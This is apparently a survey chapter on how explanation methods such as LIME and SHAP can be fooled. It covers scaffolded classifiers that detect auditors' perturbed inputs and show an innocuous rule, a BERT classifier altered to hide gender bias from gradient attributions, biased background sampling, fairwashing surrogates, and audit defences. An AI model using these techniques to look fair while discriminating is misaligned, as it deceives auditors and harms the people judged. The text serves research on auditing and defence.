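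*Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026) replaces words with synonyms at a rate of 20% and explains BERT-type classifiers using Kernel SHAP with 100 evaluations per text. That is very few evaluations, and Yang and colleagues' repeated runs disagreed widely even with twice as many. A rewording test of SHAP therefore needs reruns on the unchanged text at least as much as a test of LIME does.

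### Hate speech and content moderation

Burger and colleagues also tried XAIFooler on 300 tweets containing hate speech, to see whether it could mislead human moderators who rely on LIME. They report that it often pushed the top word out of the top two while largely preserving the meaning. On average, 78% of the top two words stayed there, a loss of 0.44 words per tweet, so the top word dropped out in at most 44% of the tweets. They give no figure for reruns on these tweets, but some of the loss is probably random error, as it was on the gender-bias tweets.

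In the paper's printed example, XAIFooler changes "think" to "thinking", a word the tweet already contains. "Thinking" rises from fifth place to first, and "liberals" falls from first to second, where a moderator would still see it. "Thinking" may have risen only because LIME's attribution for it now covers two occurrences instead of one.

No moderators took part, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone would have made a worse decision. Someone posting a hateful tweet would also need to query the platform's classifier many times to run XAIFooler. *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (2022) describes rewording rules that change explanations without any queries during the attack, but Burger and colleagues say it used gradient-based explanations.

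## Models built to recognise the explainer's inputs

XAIFooler and similar programs reword the text and leave the classifier unchanged. A company that owns the model can instead leave the inputs unchanged and build a model whose explanations look harmless. In a 2020 experiment, Slack and colleagues did this against both LIME and SHAP, using tabular data about people and communities. Their scaffolded model applies one rule to real cases and another to the perturbed inputs that the explanation method generates. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021), in *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception*, compare this to the Volkswagen scandal, in which software cut the cars' emissions only when it detected an official test.

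### A model in three parts

The company in the experiment has to get a biased model past customers and regulators, who have black-box access to it and check it with LIME or SHAP. The company builds the model from a sample of real records, such as past applications.

The deception relies on perturbed records looking different from real ones. LIME deletes words from a text, but the version for tables that Slack and colleagues tested adds random noise to the columns, so a defendant with three previous offences might end up with 3.7 or −0.2. They plotted real records and LIME's perturbed copies in two dimensions and found that the two sets were spread quite differently. SHAP's inputs are harder to spot because each value comes from either the real case or the background data, though the combinations can still be odd.

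The scaffolded model has three parts:

- A biased rule, f, decides the real cases. In the experiment it uses only the protected attribute.
- An innocuous rule, ψ, scores the perturbed inputs. It uses one or two decoy features, such as a column of random zeros and ones that has nothing to do with race.
- A detector chooses between the two rules. It is an ordinary classifier that has learned to tell real records from perturbed copies.

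### Why the explanation describes the innocuous rule

Let r(x) be 1 if the detector classifies a record x as real, and 0 if it classifies x as perturbed. The scaffolded model e is then

e(x) = ψ(x) + r(x) × [f(x) − ψ(x)]

Because LIME's explanations are linear in the model, this gives

explanation of e = explanation of ψ + explanation of r × (f − ψ)

A perturbed input that the detector recognises has r = 0 and adds nothing to the second term. The fewer perturbed inputs the detector mistakes for real ones, the smaller that term becomes. If it recognises them all, LIME explains the innocuous rule. (LIME's sample also contains the original record, but one record among thousands makes little difference.)

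Slack and colleagues show LIME's explanation of one defendant's case. With the biased rule alone, race had an attribution of −0.42 and every other feature had zero. With the scaffolded model, race had zero and the decoy had 0.42. If the detector had mistaken a random tenth of the perturbed inputs for real ones, the decoy would still have had a much larger attribution than race, at about 0.38 compared with 0.04 in size.

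Linearity also explains why changing LIME's settings doesn't stop the deception. Slack and colleagues varied the bandwidth from a fifth of its default to somewhat above it and tried a different distance measure, but the deception worked equally well. These settings only change the weights of the perturbed inputs, and the second term multiplies the weights of all recognised inputs by zero.

### Results on three datasets

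The experiment used three public datasets, with 90% of the records for building the models and 10% for testing them.

COMPAS is a risk score that courts in some US states use to predict reoffending. The COMPAS dataset, collected by the news organisation ProPublica, covers 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida, of whom 51.4% are African-American. The biased rule labels every African-American defendant high-risk and everyone else low-risk. Communities and Crime covers 1,994 US communities, and the biased rule predicts violent crime from the share of residents who are white. German Credit covers 1,000 loan applicants, 69% of them men, and the biased rule uses only gender.

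For German Credit, the decoy was an existing column, the loan rate as a percentage of income; the other decoys were artificial. With two decoys, the innocuous rule outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1.

| Dataset | Decoys | LIME ranks a decoy first | SHAP does not rank the protected attribute first |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | One artificial | 100% | 84% |
| COMPAS | Two artificial | Nearly all cases | 67% |
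| Communities and Crime | One artificial | 100% | 100% |
| Communities and Crime | Two artificial | Nearly all cases | 71% |
| German Credit | One existing | 91% | 85% |

For LIME, the protected attribute was no more likely to rank second or third than any other unused feature. The German Credit figures are less precise than the others because the test set had only 100 applicants, which gives the 91% figure a margin of error of about six percentage points.

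The paper's introduction claims that neither method flagged the protected attribute as important in any test case. The SHAP results contradict this. Race still came first for 16% of the COMPAS defendants with one decoy, which hid it more effectively than two. An auditor would normally explain more than one case, and with ten independent cases the chance of seeing race first at least once is 1 − 0.84¹⁰, or 83%, with one decoy and 98% with two. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja also argue that a few explanations that escape the manipulation would be enough to raise the alarm. LIME gave no such warning on COMPAS or Communities and Crime.

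### Why SHAP is harder to mislead

SHAP's inputs are harder to recognise than LIME's. Carmichael and Scheirer (2022), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, reran the experiment on all three datasets and measured the detector's average success rate on real and perturbed records. The rate was 99% for LIME's inputs on every dataset, but for SHAP's it was 82% on COMPAS, 71% on German Credit and 85% on Communities and Crime. Their COMPAS results imply that the detector mistook about a fifth of SHAP's perturbed inputs for real ones.

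Slack and colleagues attribute the weaker effect of two decoys to SHAP's adding-up rule. The total that SHAP must divide among the features depends on the prediction for the unaltered record, which comes from the biased rule. If no single feature accounts for that total, SHAP spreads it over several.

A calculation shows how this can bring race back to the top. Suppose the detector mistakes a share λ of the perturbed inputs for real ones, at random. With M features, the Shapley value of feature i is then

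φᵢ(e) = (1 − λ) φᵢ(ψ) + λ φᵢ(f) + (1 − λ) [f(x) − ψ(x)] / M

The first two terms are a mixture of the explanations of the two rules. The third is needed because the complete record always gets the biased rule's score, which differs from the mixture's prediction whenever the two rules disagree. This difference appears only once every feature is present, so no feature contributes more to it than any other, and each gets an equal share.

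The table shows the formula's results for a defendant whom the biased rule labels high-risk (a score of 1). The calculation uses eight features, a baseline of 0.5 and λ = 0.2.

| Decoys | Innocuous rule's score | Each decoy | Race | Each other feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 (rules agree) | +0.40 | +0.10 | 0 |
| One | 0 (rules disagree) | −0.30 | +0.20 | +0.10 |
| Two | 1 (rules agree) | +0.20 | +0.10 | 0 |
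| Two | 0 (rules disagree) | −0.10 | +0.20 | +0.10 |

The attributions in every row sum to 0.5. Two decoys split the attribution a single decoy would get, and when the rules disagree, race ranks above both. The real results are less clear-cut, partly because a real detector's errors aren't random. The equal share also matters much less in Communities and Crime, which has about a hundred columns. There, the main effect is that each decoy's attribution is halved.

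### The cost of deceiving SHAP

A detector can also mistake real cases for perturbed ones, and the scaffolded model then applies the innocuous rule to them. The version designed to fool LIME gave the same output as the biased rule on 100% of the real test records in all three datasets. For the version designed to fool SHAP, the figure was 91% on COMPAS, 80% on German Credit and 75% on Communities and Crime.

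These figures overstate how often the company's model applied the biased rule to real cases, because a random decoy agrees with that rule half the time by chance. The 75% agreement on Communities and Crime means that the detector misclassified about half of the real communities. SHAP's 100% failure rate on that dataset therefore came from a model that applied the biased rule to only about half of its real cases. Carmichael and Scheirer's rerun gave much higher agreement for Communities and Crime (97% to 99%) but similar results for the other two datasets (91% to 93% and 83%). The reason for the gap is unclear.

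Slack and colleagues also tested detectors of varying quality on COMPAS. They measured quality with the F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if a detector catches most perturbed inputs and raises few false alarms. When the detector was poor, both methods correctly ranked race first. LIME continued to do so until the score reached about 0.8, then failed almost completely. SHAP began to fail at about 0.45, but gradually, and only a very accurate detector hid race completely.

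The calculation above may explain the difference. LIME's attributions for these simple rules are probably similar for all defendants, so race stops ranking first for nearly everyone at about the same point. With SHAP, that point depends on whether the two rules agree about the defendant.

Models built to deceive LIME did not deceive SHAP, probably because their detectors had learned to recognise noisy values, and SHAP takes its values from the case and the background data. Models built to deceive SHAP had mixed success against LIME. Running both methods is therefore an easy way to check for deception, but Slack and colleagues did not report testing a model built to deceive both.

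They had built the SHAP version for background data of ten cluster centres, each the average of a group of similar records. The deception worked equally well if the auditor used five or fifteen centres, and better if the auditor replaced missing values with zeros.

### Extreme rules and artificial decoys

The experiment shows that LIME and SHAP explanations can fail to reveal that a model is completely discriminatory. An explanation that gives race no weight therefore doesn't prove that race played no part. An explanation that ranks race first is still a good reason to investigate, because a company has no motive to make a fair model look biased.

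The experiment does not show how often companies do this. The biased rules are also much simpler than any real credit or bail model. Slack and colleagues did not test more typical unfair models, which might combine income, debt and employment history with a modest penalty for one group, or use postcode as a proxy for race. A company using postcode this way might not need a detector, since race would not be among the columns that LIME or SHAP can score.

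The biased rule depends on a single column, race, which makes it easier to disguise with the innocuous rule. But a model that decides entirely by race is also very easy to catch with an outcome test, because a table of its decisions by race would show that it rated every African-American defendant high-risk and nobody else.

The artificial decoys would probably raise questions too. A regulator who learned that a bail decision depended on "uncorrelated feature 1" would want to know what that was. The German Credit test is more realistic, because the share of income that goes to a loan is a plausible reason for a credit decision. It is also the only test in which LIME sometimes failed to rank the decoy first.

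Popoola and Sheppard (2026) draw a broader conclusion in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, arguing that post-hoc methods are structurally incapable of certifying that a model treats groups by the same criteria. Their general argument is that observed data cannot settle the question without assumptions about cause and effect. The scaffolded model illustrates the problem, but tests on three datasets with a few hand-made rules couldn't establish a claim about every post-hoc method. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical survey, describes the scaffolding result more narrowly, as an attack that exploits the off-distribution inputs of LIME and Kernel SHAP.

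### Replications

Several groups have repeated the experiment, and the main result has held up. Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, obtained nearly identical results on COMPAS. In their version, LIME failed sharply once the detector's F1 score passed 0.75, and SHAP failed gradually from about 0.5. Because they ran a slightly modified copy of the original code, they confirmed that the published results are reproducible, but they probably would have repeated any mistake in the design.

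Carmichael and Scheirer's rerun covered more data and used a different measure, which scored how well each explanation's ranking matched the features the model used on real cases. The score fell in every comparison. For LIME on COMPAS, it fell from 0.31 for an openly biased model to 0.23 with one decoy and 0.10 with two. For SHAP on Communities and Crime, it fell only from 0.08 to 0.07. Such a small change is hard to interpret, because even a good explanation can score low on this measure when only one column out of a hundred matters.

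Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja repeated the attack on the same three datasets and extended it to IME, an older method that also estimates Shapley values. IME replaces some of a record's values with values from existing data and averages the changes in the score, without fitting a surrogate model. Even in its original form, it was more robust than LIME and SHAP. SHAP's vulnerability therefore depends partly on how the software estimates Shapley values and chooses substitute values.

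The detector can also be a different model from the random forest in the original experiment. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) describes a version that uses boosted decision trees and served as a test case for other kinds of attribution score.

All of these replications use the same datasets or the same basic design, so they provide better evidence about the reliability of the original figures than about realistic biased models.

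### Other models built to mislead

*Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) lists ten common types of attack on explanations, including building a deceptive model. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments* (Noppel, 2026) sorts attacks by whether the attacker manipulates the input, the dataset, the model or the wider system.

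In *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) extended their earlier work to counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to change for a rejected applicant to get a different decision. They trained neural networks on the Communities and Crime dataset for which the required change appeared to be about the same for everyone. With one explanation method, the average required change was 35.7 for the protected group and 35.3 for the others, but adding a small, fixed alteration to the others' records cut their average to 1.8. Across four explanation methods, the alteration reduced the required change by a factor of between 2.3 and 20.

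There is no detector for this deception. The explanation methods search step by step for a nearby record that the model would accept, and the alteration makes the search end at a different record. The altered networks were within one percentage point of ordinary ones in accuracy, so checking accuracy would not have revealed the manipulation.

Depending on a detector is also a risk for the company. Yuan and Dasgupta (2024), in *Fooling SHAP with Output Shuffling Attacks*, point out that a detector needs suitable training data and may stop working when new cases differ from that data. If next year's applicants are unusual, the detector may classify them as perturbed, and the model will then decide their cases by the innocuous rule.

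Yuan and Dasgupta's alternative needs no training data. It reassigns scores within a group of applicants so that, for example, men get higher scores than women. The group's average score doesn't change, and Yuan and Dasgupta prove that exact Shapley values, which they calculate from such averages, give gender an attribution of zero. However, the SHAP software only estimates these values, and in their tests it could detect the manipulation to varying degrees. The reassignment also requires a group, so it cannot affect a record that an auditor submits alone. *The Unseen Hand* (2026) extends this attack by spreading the manipulation over many small changes, which makes it harder to notice.

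### No demonstration for text so far

As of late 2026, there appears to be no published experiment in which a scaffolded text classifier or language model misleads LIME or SHAP. In 2021, Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja listed text among the kinds of data that still needed testing.

The attack could plausibly work on text classifiers. The inputs LIME creates from a text are missing about half its words on average, and Mihaila and colleagues call such inputs "broken". A detector could probably recognise many of them from their grammar alone. But real users also send fragments, lists and misspelt messages, so a text detector might raise more false alarms than one for loan records. Texts also have no column for race or gender, so a biased classifier might respond to names, pronouns and many other clues, and the innocuous rule would have to give believable scores without using any of them.

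The closest experiment on text, in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020), targeted gradient-based explanations. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues trained a BERT classifier to judge whether a biography described a surgeon or a physician. They removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data to make the classifier strongly biased. They then merged the classifier with a small second network that had large gradients on common words such as "the" but hardly affected the predictions.

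Accuracy barely changed, falling from 95.9% to 95.5%, but the average gradient attribution of a gendered pronoun fell from 0.017 to 0.006, less than that of an average word. Integrated Gradients still revealed the bias, with an attribution for these pronouns of 0.021 before the merger and 0.023 after it.

This method would not deceive an auditor who uses LIME or SHAP, because neither depends on gradients. Wang and colleagues expect that other techniques could mislead each of these methods, but they are unsure whether a single model could mislead all of them.

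## Misleading explanations made without changing the model

To use a scaffolded model, a company has to build the deception into the system that makes its decisions. It can also produce misleading explanations without changing that system, either by choosing the background data that SHAP uses for comparison or by providing an explanation of a different, fairer-looking model. The experiments on both methods, like those on scaffolded models, use tables of personal data.

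### Same scores, different attributions

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that SHAP's attributions depend on the background data, which a company could exploit. Suppose a credit model gives women with low incomes a score of 0.4 and everyone else 0.8. An auditor wants to know why a woman with a low income scores 0.4 less than the men.

If the background data contain only men with low incomes, the woman differs from them only in sex, so sex gets the whole −0.4. A man with a high income differs from her in both sex and income. Changing his values to hers one at a time lowers the score only at the second change, whichever feature changes first. Sex and income therefore get −0.2 each.

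| Men in the background data | Sex | Income | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All with low incomes | −0.40 | 0 | −0.40 |
| Half low, half high | −0.30 | −0.10 | −0.40 |
| One tenth low, nine tenths high | −0.22 | −0.18 | −0.40 |

Every row contains exact Shapley values. All the men have the same score, so an auditor who looks only at the model's outputs cannot tell the three samples apart.

The attribution for sex is still an average over the men in the sample, so here the company can't bring it any closer to zero than −0.2. Choosing different men also changes the attribution only if sex matters more in some comparisons than in others. If the model took 0.3 off every woman's score, the attribution for sex would be −0.3 whichever men the company picked.

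### An audit with a hand-picked sample

In *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022) turned this weakness into a method for passing an audit. In their scenario, the company gives the auditor the model's output for every person in its records, split by group. The auditor finds that one group scores lower on average, and the company replies that the gap has a legitimate cause.

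That reply is sometimes true. Laberge and colleagues give an artificial example of an employer hiring for a job that involves carrying heavy objects. The employer based its decisions only on height and muscle mass, but hired 73% of the men and 11% of the women. An outcome test can't settle such a dispute, so the auditor turns to SHAP.

The auditor compares people in the lower-scoring group with people in the other group, pair by pair, and averages the Shapley values. These averages add up to the gap between the groups. If the protected attribute accounts for a large part of it, the company may not use the model. For privacy reasons, and because the calculation is slow, the company supplies only a sample of each group, and the auditor can query the model freely. (Small samples are normal. Parts of the SHAP software pick 100 background records at random if the user supplies more.)

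The auditor knows the company might cheat, and compares the model's outputs on each sample with its outputs on the whole group. One test compares the full distributions of outputs, and another compares the averages.

To pass these tests, the company draws the lower-scoring group's sample honestly and manipulates the other one. It gives each person in the higher-scoring group a weight, which sets the chance of being picked, and chooses the weights that minimise

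size of the protected attribute's score + λ × distance from the full data

The distance measures how far the new weights are from equal weights. Moving weight from one person to another adds to the distance in proportion to the difference between their model outputs. In the invented example, moving weight from men with low incomes to men with high incomes adds nothing. A large λ keeps the sample's outputs close to those of the full group, and a small λ allows more manipulation. The company tries many values of λ, draws 100 samples for each and runs the auditor's own tests on them. Among the values for which the tests detect the manipulation less than 10% of the time, it keeps the one that gives the smallest score.

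### Reductions of 50% to 90%

Laberge and colleagues carried out 46 such attacks, with 200 people in each sample.

| Dataset | Records | Protected attribute | Median reduction in its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 6,150 | Race | About 90% |
| Marketing (customers of a Portuguese bank) | 41,175 | Age | About 90% |
| Adult Income (1994 US census) | 48,842 | Gender | About 50% |
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | Share of white residents | About 50% |

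The results depended partly on luck, since the most successful attack on the last two datasets also reached 90%. In one attack on Adult Income, gender went from having the most negative attribution to having the sixth most negative. The gap remained, because the auditor had already measured it, but the attack shifted its attribution to other features.

Laberge and colleagues report that the auditor consistently failed to detect the fraud. This partly follows from the method, because the company discards any setting that the tests detect too often. The tests also flag 4% to 5% of honest samples. The more informative finding is how far the score can fall within that limit. The company knew which tests the auditor would run, and the tests used only model outputs. An auditor who knew how incomes were distributed in the full data would probably notice a sample in which nine tenths of the men had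 high incomes.

Cruder methods did worse. Drawing random samples for the same length of time and keeping the best one reduced the score less, because an average over 200 people varies little from sample to sample. An earlier attack by Baniecki and Biecek altered the records themselves. The auditor's tests soon detected it on the two datasets with the most features. On Adult Income, it reduced the score by at most about 15%, even after two and a half hours.

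The main experiments hid a single feature. In Adult Income, marital status and family relationship also reveal a person's sex. When Laberge and colleagues tried to shrink the attributions of all three features at once, two fell considerably, while the third stayed about the same or grew slightly. Auditors should therefore check close proxies as well as the protected attribute.

### Who picks the records

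The sampling method developed from an attack on outcome tests. In *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara, 2019), a company publishes a subset of its data, selected to make its decisions look fair. Fukuchi and colleagues found this selection hard to detect.

Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, made cheating harder in their experiments by giving a supervisor the full dataset and seven statistical tests, some of which also compare people's features. They measured fairness by dividing the lower group's rate of favourable outcomes by the higher group's. A common legal threshold for this ratio is 0.8.

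For Adult Income the true ratio was 0.30. Among samples that passed every test, the highest ratio was 0.54 with a tenth of the data and 0.42 with a fifth. On a bank-account fraud dataset, where only about 1% of cases are positive, the ratio rose from 0.35 to a perfect 1 with a tenth of the data and to 0.80 with a fifth. Larger samples and more tests therefore limit how much cheating can raise the ratio, but the size of this effect depends on the data.

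These experiments did not use SHAP, but Lafargue and colleagues' main advice, not to let the company choose the sample freely, also applies to background data. The auditor in Laberge and colleagues' scenario could easily follow it, because they already have a list of everyone's outputs. They could pick 200 rows at random, ask for those people's records and check that the model returns the listed outputs. To manipulate the explanation, the company would then have to falsify records rather than just select them.

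Like the choice of records, routine data preparation can change the SHAP scores for the same model. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) shows this for steps such as sorting a feature's values into bands. An analyst might have good reasons for doing this, which makes bad intent hard to prove.

### Fairwashing with a surrogate model

A company that supplies the explanation itself has more freedom, because it can present a surrogate model as a summary of how the real one decides. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, wrote a program called LaundryML to find surrogates that agree with the real model on most decisions but treat the groups more equally.

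The surrogates are rule lists, which are chains of if-then rules applied in order until one fits. LaundryML minimises

(1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

Disagreement is the share of people for whom the rule list and the real model give different predictions. Unfairness is the difference between the groups' rates of favourable predictions. A higher β makes the rule list fairer and usually less faithful.

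In the main scenario, a group of people sue the company and demand to know how it decided their cases. The real model is a random forest. For each dataset, Aïvodji and colleagues ran the program with 12 settings and generated 50 rule lists per setting. They then picked the most faithful of the lists that were at most half as unfair as the forest.

| Dataset | Agreement with the forest | Unfairness of the forest | Unfairness of the rule list |
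|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 90.8% | 0.13 | 0.058 |
| COMPAS | 74.8% | 0.17 | 0.080 |

They also ran FairML, a tool that ranks features by importance using only black-box access. On Adult Income, gender was the second most important feature for the forest and the least important for the rule list. On COMPAS, race fell from fifth to thirteenth.

The COMPAS rule list would be risky to use in court, since it contradicts the decision for one person in four. Explaining each person's case separately avoids this problem. Aïvodji and colleagues did this for 2,634 women and 285 black defendants who had received unfavourable predictions. With a high β, they found a rule list for each person that gave the same answer as the forest and was at most half as unfair among similar people.

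### Why high agreement proves little

Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, extended the tests to four datasets, four kinds of model and four measures of unfairness. This time the most successful surrogates were less than half as unfair as the real model and still agreed with it on more than 92% of decisions for Adult Income, 96% for Marketing, 81% for COMPAS and 90% for a dataset of Taiwanese credit-card customers. (The last figure is the least impressive, because the models for that dataset had gaps of only two or three percentage points to begin with.)

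A surrogate can agree with a model on nearly every applicant and still hide much of the gap in approval rates between groups. Suppose a model approves 40% of men and 27% of women, and a third of the applicants are women. A surrogate that makes the same decisions, except that it approves another 7 out of every 100 women, cuts the gap from 13 points to 6, hiding more than half of it. It disagrees with the model on 7% of a third of the applicants, or 2.3% of the total, so its agreement is 97.7%.

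In the 2021 tests, a surrogate tailored to one group of people usually did about as well on people the company had not seen when building it. Aïvodji and colleagues had hoped it would fail on them, which would have given auditors a way to expose it. Surrogates often worked for other models too. One surrogate for Adult Income agreed with a neural network on 95% of decisions, and with three other kinds of model on 93% to 95%. A company could therefore update its model and keep the same misleading explanation.

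One proposed way to measure the risk of fairwashing is to take all surrogate models that agree with the original model to a similar degree and find how unfair the least and most unfair ones are. A wide range gives a company more freedom to choose a surrogate that looks fair. The range was wider for the Adult Income dataset than for COMPAS, which fits the finding that fairwashing was easier on Adult Income.

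Fairwashing works only if the auditor trusts the company's surrogate. The surrogate doesn't affect the real decisions, so an outcome test on the random forest would still show a gap of 0.13.

### The bouncer's excuse

A nightclub bouncer who turns someone away because of their skin colour may blame their shoes instead. In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) prove that a person who receives one decision and one explanation cannot rule out this kind of lie.

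The proof divides the features into protected ones and permitted ones. Suppose a model rejects an applicant partly because of a protected attribute. To hide this, the company needs a rule that uses only permitted features and also rejects the applicant. Such a rule always exists, because it could reject everyone who has exactly this applicant's permitted features and accept everyone else. The company then explains this rule instead of the real model. The applicant can check that the explanation fits their own details and leads to the decision they received. Both checks succeed, but an honest company could have given the same explanation.

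Half of all possible harmless rules reject this applicant, because every harmless rule has an opposite that gives everyone the other answer, and exactly one of the two rejects the applicant.

Le Merrer and Trédan show how to use a decision tree to produce misleading explanations that are more convincing than "we reject people exactly like you". Suppose a bank requires an income of €30,000 from men and €40,000 from women, and rejects a woman who earns €35,000. Their method deletes the question about sex from the tree and keeps the branch that she followed, which leaves the rule "reject anyone who earns less than €40,000". This rule is consistent with her rejection, but it hides that the bank would have accepted a man with the same income.

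The lie is exposed if the bank accepts a man who also earns €35,000 and has the same permitted features. Le Merrer and Trédan call the two applicants an incoherent pair, because no rule that uses only permitted features can accept one and reject the other. Every model that uses a protected attribute to decide has at least one such pair, so a complete search would always find one, but it may take too long to be practical.

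### How many pairs an auditor needs

Le Merrer and Trédan estimated this with the German Credit data. They trained 30 small neural networks to classify customers as good or bad risks. They treated employment, age, foreign nationality, and a single column combining sex and marital status as protected. For each of 50 customers, they replaced the protected values with those of each of the other 49 in turn and checked whether the decision changed.

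If a share p of the pairs is incoherent and the auditor draws pairs independently, the number needed to find at least one with probability c is

n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

| Values replaced | Decisions changed | Pairs for a 99% chance | Pairs for a 99.9% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 4.25% | 107 | 160 |
| Sex and marital status only | 0.27% | 1,704 | 2,555 |

Le Merrer and Trédan say that 99% confidence requires 160 and 2,555 pairs, but by the formula, those numbers give 99.9% confidence, and 99% requires about a third fewer. The networks also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 3.13 percentage points when all four values were replaced, so some would require far more pairs than the number calculated from the average.

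The networks were ordinary classifiers that nobody had designed to discriminate, and stronger discrimination is easier to catch. Suppose a model accepts 50% of men, would accept only 40% of women with the same permitted features, and never accepts a woman if it would reject the matching man. Then 10% of pairs are incoherent, and checking 44 pairs gives a 99% chance of finding at least one incoherent pair. If the model would accept only 5% of the women, 45% of pairs are incoherent, and checking eight is enough for the same chance.

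A rejected applicant can't submit a hundred versions of the same application, and a company could block anyone who tried. But a few thousand queries is a small number for an auditor with black-box access, since LIME uses more than that by default to explain a single prediction.

### What the proof assumes

The bouncer argument applies to explanations that the company provides. It does not show that an auditor's own LIME or SHAP explanation of the real model is false, although a scaffolded model can produce false ones. The argument also assumes that the company can invent a new rule for each person. A company that had to publish one rule for everybody could still fairwash with a surrogate, but people could find cases where the surrogate disagreed with real decisions.

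Requiring a believable rule would hardly help a lone applicant, because the bank can nearly always name a threshold just above the applicant's income. It would help people who compare cases. If the bank accepted a man who earned €32,000, it could not credibly tell a woman who earned €35,000 that her income was too low.

The definition of discrimination is a more serious limitation, because a model counts as harmless if changing the protected attribute never changes its decision. A bank that uses postcode as a proxy for race would therefore have no incoherent pairs, provided that postcode is a permitted feature. The test also assumes that the model always gives the same answer to the same input. If the model has a random element, or if the company updates it between two queries, even truthful explanations could produce an incoherent pair.

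People who cannot send their own queries could still pool the decisions and explanations they have received. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, studied this approach for explanations that, like LIME's, describe a model near one input. Checking such an explanation requires data from other people to whom it also applies. If an explanation applies to one person in 100,000, a pool of 100,000 people contains on average only one other person it covers. They prove that the amount of data needed grows as the region where an explanation applies gets smaller. These regions are often tiny when there are many features. The result does not cover SHAP, which doesn't define a region in which its explanation should hold.

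### Choosing among true explanations

A company may be able to mislead people by leaving out part of the truth, without inventing a rule. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a bank that favours one demographic group and tells a rejected applicant that doubling their income would have got them the loan. The bank leaves out that belonging to the favoured group would also have been enough.

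In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) show how a company could defend choosing an explanation that hides the role of gender. In their example, a model rejects a 30-year-old woman who earns €25,000 in a temporary job. It would accept her if she were a man earning €28,000. It would also accept her if she were 31, had a permanent job and earned €26,000. The first explanation changes two features and the second changes three, so a company that promises the shortest explanation has to reveal the role of gender. If it instead promises the smallest total change, with every feature rescaled to run from 0 to 1, it gives the second explanation, whose total change is 1.025 compared with 1.044 for the first. Both criteria are common, and the company can pick one after looking at the results. Hinns and colleagues found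 that such choices can be hard to detect even with full access to the procedure that generates the explanations.

### What the company has to control

| Method | What the company must control | How an auditor could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolded model | The model that makes the decisions | Compare its decisions on real cases across groups |
| Selected background data | The records that the auditor gives to SHAP | Draw the records at random from the full data |
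| Fairwashed surrogate | The surrogate that stands in for the model | Run an outcome test on the real model |
| A harmless rule for each decision | Each person's explanation | Query pairs that differ only in protected attributes |
| Choice among true explanations | Which explanation people receive | Change only the protected attribute and query the model |

Popoola and Sheppard call fairwashing a structural risk of all post-hoc explanations. From the table, the risk seems to depend a good deal on how the audit is organised. Selecting background data works only if the auditor accepts the company's sample, and the last three methods work only if the auditor accepts the company's explanation. An auditor who draws the records and computes the attributions independently prevents all four, but can still be deceived by a scaffolded model. A rejected applicant usually has only the company's explanation,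 and so lacks these protections. Le Merrer and Trédan suggest that cryptographic proofs might one day make such explanations trustworthy.

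## Trials of defences against manipulated explanations

Most proposed defences target scaffolded models, which can deceive even an independent auditor. Some try to detect these models by their odd behaviour on perturbed inputs, and others make those inputs harder for the models to recognise. A rejected applicant who has only the company's explanation needs different protection, which cryptography can partly provide.

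The trials against manipulated models used tables of personal data, usually those from the original attack, and none used text. Many tested a defence only against models whose builders didn't know about it. A company that knows how the auditor makes perturbed inputs can train its detector on those inputs, so success against an unaware opponent is much weaker evidence than success against an informed one.

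### Comparing each decision with decisions on similar records

A scaffolded model tends to treat perturbed inputs differently from the real records closest to them. For example, when LIME makes an unrealistic copy of an African-American defendant's record, the nearest real records mostly belong to African-American defendants, whom the biased rule labels high-risk. But the innocuous rule labels the copy, and if that rule uses a random decoy feature, the copy's label will differ from its neighbours' about half the time.

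Carmichael and Scheirer turned this into a test. The auditor must already have a set of realistic records, collected without the company's help, and black-box access to the model. The model only has to return decisions, and the auditor doesn't need to know which decisions are correct. The test has four steps:

1. Submit some of the real records to the model and store its decisions.
2. For any other record, find the nearest stored records and separate those with the same decision from those with the other decision.
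3. Give the record the score d_other / (d_same + d_other), where the two distances are typical distances to each group.
4. Score the remaining real records and the copies that LIME or SHAP makes from them, and compare the two sets of scores.

If the neighbours with the same decision are at distance 1 and those with the other decision are at distance 3, the score is 0.75. If the distances are swapped, the score is 0.25, which suggests the decision is out of place. Carmichael and Scheirer compare the areas under the two cumulative curves of scores, which amounts to subtracting the copies' average score from the real records' average. They treat a large gap as a sign of deception.

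| Dataset | LIME: openly biased model | LIME: scaffolded models | SHAP: openly biased model | SHAP: scaffolded models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.11 | 0.30, 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.20, 0.25 |
| German Credit | 0.07 | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.09 | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.13, 0.12 |

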